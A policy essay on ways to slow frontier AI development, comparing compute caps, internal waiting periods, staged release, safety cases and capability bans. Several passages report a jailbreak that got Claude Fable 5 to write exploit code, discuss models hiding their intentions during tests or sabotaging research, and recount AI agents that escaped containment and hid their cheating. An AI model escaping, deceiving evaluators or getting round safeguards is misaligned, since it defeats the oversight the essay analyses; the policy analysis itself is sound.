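A *waiting period* restricts which models may help with research, but not how a company uses its chips. In the AI Futures Project's version, companies could use a model for AI research only after some months, perhaps nine, had passed since it finished training. Human researchers would continue working with help from older models. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities, and a qualified government agency could extend it substantially.

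The rule must define when the wait starts, because developers improve a model in small steps and save many versions, called *checkpoints*, along the way. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights. For a fixed number of days after that, the developer could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would initially last 10 days and might rise to 90, since more capable models may have faults that take longer to find. The rule would cover a family of models once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait.

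Developers could keep training the checkpoint in the meantime. If the rule also blocked training, they would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and better methods would accumulate until training resumed. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, such as a model that was already doing damage.

A company's staff can often use a new model before the public can. A waiting period on research could reverse that order, because the company could sell the model as soon as it was ready for release but would have to keep it out of its own research for months. The AI Futures Project thinks this is likely, and that it would be good for society to see what a model can do before the company uses it to build the next one.

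That benefit depends on how the government writes the rule. Some versions delay outside use as well as internal use, so customers also wait. If only the developer has to wait, other AI companies could buy access and use the new model in their own research from the day it is released. The nine-month rule avoids this by applying to all AI research, whoever does it.

In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI*, Brinton proposes letting companies use only publicly released models for their research. Brinton calculates that between late February and late September 2026, the models available to most Anthropic employees were on average about 5 points ahead of its public models on a capabilities index. Brinton doesn't expect this rule alone to slow progress enough. The rule would also give companies a reason to release models before they were ready, so that they could start using them.

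### How long a delay would a wait produce?

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains that research continues during a 60-day wait because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Each wait therefore sets research back only a little, but these delays add up over successive generations of models, so the total can be longer than a single wait.

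Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate the effects of Amodei's proposals. Gould and Bostock used the group's latest model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive. The table shows these results alongside Larsen and Dean's estimate for a cap.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% research-compute cap | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |
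| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
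| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |

These are all forecasts from one group or its model, so Gould and Bostock's results are not an independent check on Lifland's. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. Lifland also assumes that the 60-to-90-day wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei would apply it only to significantly more capable models, so the resulting delay would probably be shorter.

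Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals in their present form would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for. On these estimates, only the research cap comes close to providing that much time.

### Anthropic's first steps

Anthropic has voluntarily begun a small version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei describes this as an experiment and a first small step.

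The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks it is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that Anthropic is six model generations away from losing control of its AI. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Even this assumes no progress during the waits, so it is more generous to Anthropic than the estimates in the table. Häggström also objects that Amodei wants waits of 60 to 90 days but won't adopt them without guarantees that competitors will do the same. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

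Lifland also wants much longer waits, but calls the expected delay from a 14-day wait "non-negligible" and sees value in practicing the method. A company that tries it has to decide which tasks count as capabilities research, keep its staff from using a model they already have, and handle exceptions, as it would under a longer, compulsory wait. The trial would show little about how much a 90-day wait would slow research, since a model two weeks old is still close to the newest one.

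Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In an essay excerpted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the main reasons were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

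Lifland's estimate of a two- or three-day delay is much shorter than the six-week wait because Anthropic postponed one training run and did not stop its research. Its staff could keep looking for better methods and use them when the run began. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Even if it does, a company that postpones one training run may lose far less time than the length of the postponement. Anthropic may still have gained what it wanted, since a few weeks could be enough to fix a security weakness.

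### When caps and waiting periods slow progress most

A cap reduces the resources for research as soon as it takes effect, however capable AI is by then. The effect of a waiting period depends on how fast models are improving. Researchers lose little by using a nine-month-old model when progress is slow, but when progress is fast, that model may be much less capable than a new one. In the AI Futures Project's forecasts, the nine-month rule therefore allows faster progress than compute minimums while AI is less capable, and slower progress later.

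The group would rather gain time late, when it expects the risks to be greatest and AI to be more useful for safety research. But a constant research share adds most of its time at lower levels of capability. Early delay still has some value while companies can't yet protect their models from theft and copying.

Waiting periods also postpone when a model could sabotage research or give its successor goals of its own. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself may find these periods easier to accept. If the doubters are right, old models remain almost as good as new ones and the rule costs companies little.

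*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) slightly favors caps over waiting periods. Leaving politics aside, it recommends using both, a cap for the immediate slowdown and a waiting period for its long-term benefits. If one proves much more feasible, it recommends pushing for that one.

Compliance with both rules has to be verified. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a waiting period requires checks on compute, because a company could use the forbidden model on chips that nobody monitors.

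### Did chips or AI labor speed up Anthropic's research?

Whether to restrict chips or models also depends on which is driving progress. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees.

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice the earlier pace, at least on well-defined tasks. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

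This goes beyond the evidence available in August, when Epoch AI had found no recent speed-up. Much of the difference comes from unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can argue that there was one jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The internal models don't fit that pattern.

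The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Outsiders also can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

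How much of the acceleration to credit to AI matters in practice for Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration must plausibly result from AI automating the work, not from more compute or other inputs. Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it might imminently reach this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads METR's findings as evidence that Anthropic already has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

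Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share of that acceleration below 50%. Human and AI researchers come up with ideas and write the code to test them, but running the tests requires chips. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Compute here means what a company uses for research, including its many experiments, whereas METR ruled out the growth of *training* compute.

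If AI makes a research team *K* times as productive, the team has more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to give it *K* times as much compute. With that compute, progress becomes *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K* times as fast. Measured in logarithms, 55% of the gain comes from labor and 45% from compute. If METR's 80% includes this extra compute, AI labor accounts for 44% of the whole acceleration and compute for 36%. METR did not attribute the other 20% to AI.

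Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it. If chips were scarce or expensive, the company may have added fewer, and AI's share would be closer to METR's figure. The two estimates also partly address different questions. If Anthropic bought chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was the original cause of the whole gain. But a regulator wants to know what would happen without those chips, and in that case many of the new ideas would go untested.

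On either account, a cap on research compute should slow progress. Larsen and Dean's cap restricts both AI labor and experiments, because it covers the chips that run them. A waiting period restricts only the quality of the AI labor.

Under Greenblatt's formula, if the cap cuts research compute from 64% to 15% of the total and labor stays the same, progress slows by 48%. If a waiting period instead makes researchers 10% less productive by forcing them to use older models, progress slows by only about 6%. To match the cap, a waiting period would have to cut effective labor by about 70%, which is roughly what would happen if AI had more than tripled researchers' output and they then had to work without it. Waiting 60 days for a new model probably reduces their productivity much less than that today, but the loss would grow if progress kept accelerating.

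## Does staged release slow progress, or only access?

In a *staged release*, a developer gives a new model to a few users first and to more users later, while its own staff keep working with it. This restricts people outside the company, whereas a waiting period restricts what the company does with its own new model. On its own, staged release does the opposite of slowing progress while AI continues to spread, because the public waits while research goes on. Developers have used it since 2019 for a different purpose, to give other people time to prepare for a new capability.

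### Forms of staged release

In the strictest form of staged release, only selected partners may use the model, usually for an agreed purpose. A developer can also open the model to the public but keep the weights on its own servers, where customers send their requests. The company can then refuse a request, ban an abuser or withdraw the model. It can also reserve the most sensitive uses for people who prove who they are and what they do. Through its Cyber Verification Program, for example, Anthropic switches off certain safeguards for security professionals with a legitimate reason to look for weaknesses in software. The last stage is to publish the weights, which a developer can't undo because anyone may have kept a copy.

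The early stages work only if the weights stay secret. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Staged release also requires someone to choose the early users. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested a neutral "staged release board", partly so that auditors would not fear losing access if they reported unflattering results. OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in 2026 chose their first partners themselves.

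### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on February 14, 2019. It published only a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. The company wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) that it feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse and spam. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications.

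Many academics were unimpressed. Howard (2019) recounted in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that some of them argued the model was nothing special and OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. In May the company adopted the term "staged release" and published the next larger version.

| Month in 2019 | Largest version released | Share of the full model's parameters |
|---|---|---|
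| February | 124 million parameters | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

Four outside institutions studied the larger versions in the meantime. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the three largest versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. The small difference between the last two scores made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. A center on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

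By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University released their copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original in November. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how the pair replicated the model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and no earlier experience of language modeling.

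The delay had no visible effect on the frontier. By August the chip company NVIDIA had trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the one OpenAI was still holding back. OpenAI hadn't tried to slow research. In its February announcement, it had argued that nobody could control research of this kind without slowing AI as a whole.

In the final version of *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues concluded that staged release mainly affects attackers with little or moderate skill. They had found discussion of misuse on public forums, but no sign that anyone was building tools for it. This is weak evidence that the delay worked, because we would expect the same findings if GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

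### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The danger was easier to demonstrate in 2026. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not release it to the public. Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that Anthropic instead gave access to a group of technology and cybersecurity firms, under the name Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. All of them used the model on servers, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to cover their use.

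Simon Willison, a software developer who had no part in the project, thought the restriction was justified. He expected other models to have similar abilities soon (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by May 22. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain, and the model flagged 6,202 apparently serious flaws. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated.

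Fixing the flaws was much slower. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious ones to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75. Across all severities, it had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to an open-source security mailing list, gives these totals. Some of the reports were only weeks old, and Anthropic thought its count of patches was incomplete. But several maintainers were short of time, and a few asked the company to slow down.

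On June 2, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would probably need the most advanced security tools. About 200 organizations now had access to this one. The company also wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a public release.

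Anthropic released such a model, Claude Fable 5, a week later, on June 9. It was the first publicly available model of the Mythos class, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called *classifiers* check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests as well.

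### How long was the head start?

Defenders had 63 days between the launch of Glasswing and the release of Fable 5. By convention, someone who finds a flaw gives the software's maintainers 90 days before publishing it, so even a flaw reported on the first day might have been unpatched when Fable 5 came out. The classifiers reduced that danger, but how soon attackers could get a similar model with weaker safeguards, or none, mattered more.

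By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had come close to Mythos Preview. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview on simulated attacks against small, undefended company networks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview completed one of these attacks in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a harder attack, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. On shorter tasks, both models did so well that the test could barely measure their abilities. By June 12, GPT-5.5 was available to the public.

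Whether that counts as a comparable model depends on the threshold. On June 2, Anthropic expected many other companies to need 6 to 12 months to reach the Mythos class, and later that month a US official said no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos. So Glasswing's partners probably had a lead of several months over attackers seeking a model as capable as Mythos, but only one or two months over anyone willing to use a slightly weaker one. They used that time well to find flaws, but it was too short to fix most of the ones in open-source software. Even with a longer delay, fixes would have come only as fast as the maintainers could work.

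### Government review before release

Governments can also help decide when a model is released. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order does not authorize any mandatory license or approval.

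The White House had shelved a nearly identical draft in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). That draft allowed up to 90 days of early access, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A review of any of these lengths could delay customers' access, but the developer could keep training and using the model.

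In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the review to be compulsory. It compared frontier models to aircraft, which regulators must certify before they carry passengers. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model posed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse its release. The law would limit this power to the four dangers and protect companies from political favoritism. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking rules to lock in its dominance.

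Blocking a release helps against the first two dangers because outsiders would carry out most of the attacks. It helps much less against automated research, because the developer is the most likely to use a model for that and already has it. The waiting period that Amodei proposed in November at least partly addresses this problem.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 had been public for three days when the government intervened. The most detailed outside account is Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. At least five other companies called officials too. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1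 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and nobody had objected.

The formal order came at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls, which normally restrict sales abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The order did not mention American users, but Anthropic cut off all customers to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to a later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). Its other models stayed available.

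The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders normally ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the company could have avoided the affair with a quick fix or pause.

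*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 selected American companies and agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defense. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

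The June 2 order ruled out compulsory licensing under its voluntary framework. Within two weeks, someone familiar with the Fable dispute described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime", and an official said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

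For nearly three weeks, the public lost access to the most capable model it had ever had, while Anthropic's American staff could still use it. Only the order's ban on use by foreign employees might have slowed research, and the stated purpose of that ban was to keep the models from foreigners.

### Indirect effects on the frontier

Staged release could still slow progress by reducing the developer's revenue. A company that sells its best model to 50 customers earns less from it than one that sells it to everybody, so it has less to spend on chips. The effect is probably small when the delay lasts two months and investors are paying for much of the hardware. A long ban on release would slow progress more, because companies build expensive models expecting to sell them.

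In the short run, staged release may instead speed up research by freeing chips that would have served customers. Larsen and Dean's example company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. Suppose holding back a new model leaves customer demand a quarter lower than it would have been, and the company moves the spare chips to research. Research compute then rises by about 7%, and research goes about 4% faster if its speed grows with the square root of compute. Requiring the company to use a minimum share of its compute to serve customers would prevent this.

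Safeguards also require staff. In the month before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. If some of those people would otherwise have been building the next model, a demanding release standard slows frontier progress a little, though the company can hire more people.

Staged release has a clearer effect on copying. A rival can't distill a model without its outputs, and during Glasswing only approved organizations could get them. This holds back the companies behind the leader, such as makers of open-weight models, which Epoch AI found to be four months behind on average in 2026, but it doesn't delay the leader. If a government were slowing the leader by other means, restricting access to the leader's newest model would help keep rivals from catching up.

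### The gap between company and public

The longer a company holds a model back, the further its own tools get ahead of everyone else's. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes this gap at OpenAI. When the company released GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it did not plan to release that model for months. Delaney and Acharya warn that dangerous abilities appear first in such internal models, and that these models are increasingly able to do AI research. Brinton's figures for Anthropic in 2026 also show a gap.

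Fable 5 narrowed the gap in access between selected partners and the public but did not close it. From June 9, the partners could use Mythos 5 for security work that was blocked in Fable 5, the public model, which passed blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The partners included some of the largest companies in the world. A small software firm with the same need for protection had to wait for an invitation or use Fable 5.

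The gap also leaves outsiders with less evidence about how fast AI is progressing, as METR's study of Anthropic's unreleased models showed. If AI is speeding up its own development, the company with the unreleased model benefits before the public learns about it.

Some gap is unavoidable, since a company has to test a model before selling it, and a rule that forced immediate release would be reckless. Early access for government testers can at least reduce the difference in knowledge. But the executive order counts its 30 days back from a planned release to trusted partners, so the period never begins if a company keeps its strongest model for its own research and never plans to release it.

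## Can rules restrict dangerous capabilities and leave the rest alone?

A compute threshold treats a cancer-screening model and a hacking model alike if both exceed it, and a research-compute cap slows a careful company as much as a reckless one. More selective rules would depend on what a model can do or how much risk it creates. If they worked, users could keep existing models and get new ones that were not dangerous. But someone would have to measure the danger, and the abilities that make a model dangerous are often the ones customers pay for.

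### A ceiling on risk

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Under a rule based on safety cases, a company that can't convince outside assessors has to stop until it can. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project described a version with a numerical limit on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. The limit might be 1% per company per month, for example. Several assessors with roughly the access of employees would estimate the risk from a company's work in advance, because nobody can learn from an irreversible failure. The government would then use a weighted average of their estimates.

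The 1% comes from an illustrative scenario with three frontier companies. It begins when AI fully automates coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. At full speed, this takes 1.5 years, with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control. The assessors believe regulation could lower that chance to about 40% without letting China overtake the United States.

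Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carries the same independent risk *p*, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *p*)^54. Setting that to 60% gives a *p* of 0.94%, or roughly 1%. But 18 months is how long development would take at full speed, and the rule is meant to slow it down. If the same period took three years, a monthly risk of 0.94% would give a total risk of 64%, and keeping the total at 40% would require a monthly ceiling of about 0.5%. The government therefore can't infer much about total risk from a monthly ceiling unless it also knows how many months the danger will last.

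The group calls its own 1% figure "enormously high". The US Federal Aviation Administration allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% risk spread evenly over a month is about 14,000 times higher per hour, and the failure would be far worse than a plane crash. The group still thinks even 1% might be extremely hard to achieve, because AI would be changing so fast.

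In August it still called a risk ceiling its best guess at the ideal regulation. A company could earn permission to advance by making its models safer, perhaps with a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read, or with closer monitoring of the models it runs internally. Neither step would change what a company is allowed to do under a compute cap. The ceiling would also put most of the delay where the risk is highest, and ordinary services would continue if assessors found little risk in them.

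### Conditions tied to capability and safety

Amodei favors a similar condition without a numerical ceiling. Under his proposals, a company could not train or deploy a model past a certain level of capability unless safety and security had improved to match. Companies would assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could stop training, internal use, or commercial release through a defined administrative process. The proposals would therefore cover unreleased models, which rules on public release miss.

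He argues that models at the same level of capability can be more or less dangerous, depending on how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can see what the model is doing, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. If that is right, a rule should respond to those choices. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, made a related argument in 2023 for company policies that halt development at set capability levels until the company meets specified safety conditions. Hubinger argued that such a pause has a clear way to end, whereas a pause of fixed length may expire with nothing solved.

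In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he objects that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful work can make the risks of much stronger AI very small. If nobody knows how to make a sufficiently capable model safe, an honest assessor would have to block it indefinitely, and the rule would become the pause that Amodei rejects.

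Lifland supports giving the government power to block models, arguing that companies can't be trusted to weigh the public's interest against their own. But Lifland expects contested judgment calls under any procedure, and prefers caps on research compute.

### Why not start with safety cases?

The AI Futures Project has since published a fuller argument against relying on safety cases now. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) imagines a "magic box" that could tell with perfect accuracy whether deploying a model would cause direct harm, and argues that stopping only when the box gave a warning would still be a mistake. A company with poor security might have its methods stolen before it had built anything dangerous itself. If it had never practiced stopping, it might also be unable to stop in time once the warning came. And a promise to stop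 later would do less to persuade a rival country than slowing down today, when doing so puts the company at a disadvantage.

Westover also argues that if regulators judge companies by what their deployed models do, companies have a reason to deploy less and to avoid tests in which a model might misbehave. The public would then see less of what AI can do, and users might lose access to safe models.

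Westover says nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Suppose assessors start by thinking there is a 20% chance that a model would seize control if it could. To lower that to 1%, they need evidence about 25 times as likely to appear if the model is safe as if it is not. Good behavior in tests may be much weaker evidence than that, since a model hiding its intentions would also behave well. Because there is little firm evidence and a lot of money at stake, Westover expects assessors to approve dangerous models, so that companies carry on as before with official approval. Vague standards would also make it easier to favor one company over another.

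As a stopgap while researchers develop a proper science of risk assessment, Westover would prefer limits that need less judgment. Examples are a six-month waiting period, a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for AI research, and a cap on research compute at zero or 10% of what companies spend on compute at the end of 2026. In August the group had already placed the risk ceiling last in its sequence and warned that it needed the most preparation, so this is less of a reversal than the title suggests.

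I think Westover has the better of the argument about timing.

A blunt limit can work before anyone can measure the danger, but it will also stop some research that a good assessor would have allowed.

### Restricting only some kinds of AI

Forethought, a research organization, has outlined an international AI project that would restrict training by purpose. The project would have a monopoly only on training that exceeds a compute threshold and aims at AI that could meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, or produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could train large models for any other purpose, whereas many proposals for an international project would give it control of all training above a compute threshold.

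Automated AI research is first on the list because Forethought considers it the source of most of the other problems. Without it, AI would take longer to get from systems people can easily control to superintelligence, and a small lead over rivals would be less likely to become decisive.

Companies might need permission for each large training run, which they would get if they were trustworthy, accepted oversight and agreed not to advance the automation of AI research. Or the law might ban models with certain capabilities and let companies judge whether their own runs comply, which is less restrictive but riskier. In either case, only a handful of companies could afford such runs, so inspectors could test models at intervals during training or work inside the companies. Forethought admits that the law couldn't specify every prohibited capability, but points out that it can't specify every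 kind of financial fraud either.

It also proposes that governments speed up protective kinds of AI with grants, prizes and promises to buy. Its examples include AI for forecasting, policy analysis and finding agreements that benefit both sides. Countries outside the project would also get many of the benefits of these tools, so they would have less reason to race.

These rules are weakest where they have to separate one kind of AI from another. A model that writes and debugs software for customers has much of what it needs to write and debug AI experiments. Forecasting and policy advice also require broad knowledge and reasoning, whereas a program can play superhuman chess and do nothing else. Forethought itself warns that the list might leave out a dangerous capability, or that somebody might add a prohibited one to a permitted model through further training.

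### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro while improving its other abilities. It removed cybersecurity material from the model's training data and practice environments while trying to preserve general programming skill. On an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without the precautions, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which relays Reuters. The model's predecessor had scored 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

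| Model | Score on hacking test |
|---|---|
| Predecessor | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with hacking data removed | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the precautions | 90.5% |

The filtering therefore prevented about a sixth of the increase (9.5 of 57.5 points). The test may understate the effect because scores bunch together near the top, and the filtered model failed twice as often as the unfiltered one. But it was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

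This is probably because hacking draws on general skills. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which used much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. A model that gets better at reading code, using tools and finishing long jobs also gets better at breaking into software, even if nobody trains it to. More thorough filtering might remove more of the hacking skill, but it would probably also do more harm to the model's programming ability.

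Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid publishing weights that would raise the upper limit of hacking ability. Once it published the model's weights in early November, anyone with suitable data and hardware could try to train the missing skill back in, which is the danger Forethought describes. Leaving out the skill also makes the model less useful to defenders, since Moonshot argues that open models let more organizations check their own software. Filtering may work better for biological weapons if the dangerous knowledge is more specialized, but the Kimi result isn't enough to establish this.

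### A ban defined by traits

A law can also prohibit models with certain abilities, but what it covers then depends on how it defines those abilities. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026. It would permanently ban developing and deploying superintelligence, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process in place. MeriTalk reports that the regulator would be a cabinet-level agency.

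Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as superintelligent if its capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if somebody could easily modify it to reach that level. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. Common Dreams adds that the bill would prohibit programs able to subvert shutdown commands.

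The test of general ability is much broader than the other, because a system only has to match people, not far surpass them. The summary doesn't specify whether a system must match an average person or an expert, or how many domains count as a broad range. Today's leading models already match or beat skilled people at many kinds of programming, mathematics and research, so a court could plausibly find that some of them qualify. The wording on easy modification could extend the ban to open-weight models that don't meet the test unmodified. Reason magazine argued in November that the ban would criminalize today's AI.

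The shutdown test might also apply to existing models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped containment and tried to hide their cheating. Escaping a test environment is different from resisting a shutdown, but a prosecutor could argue that a model able to do one could do the other.

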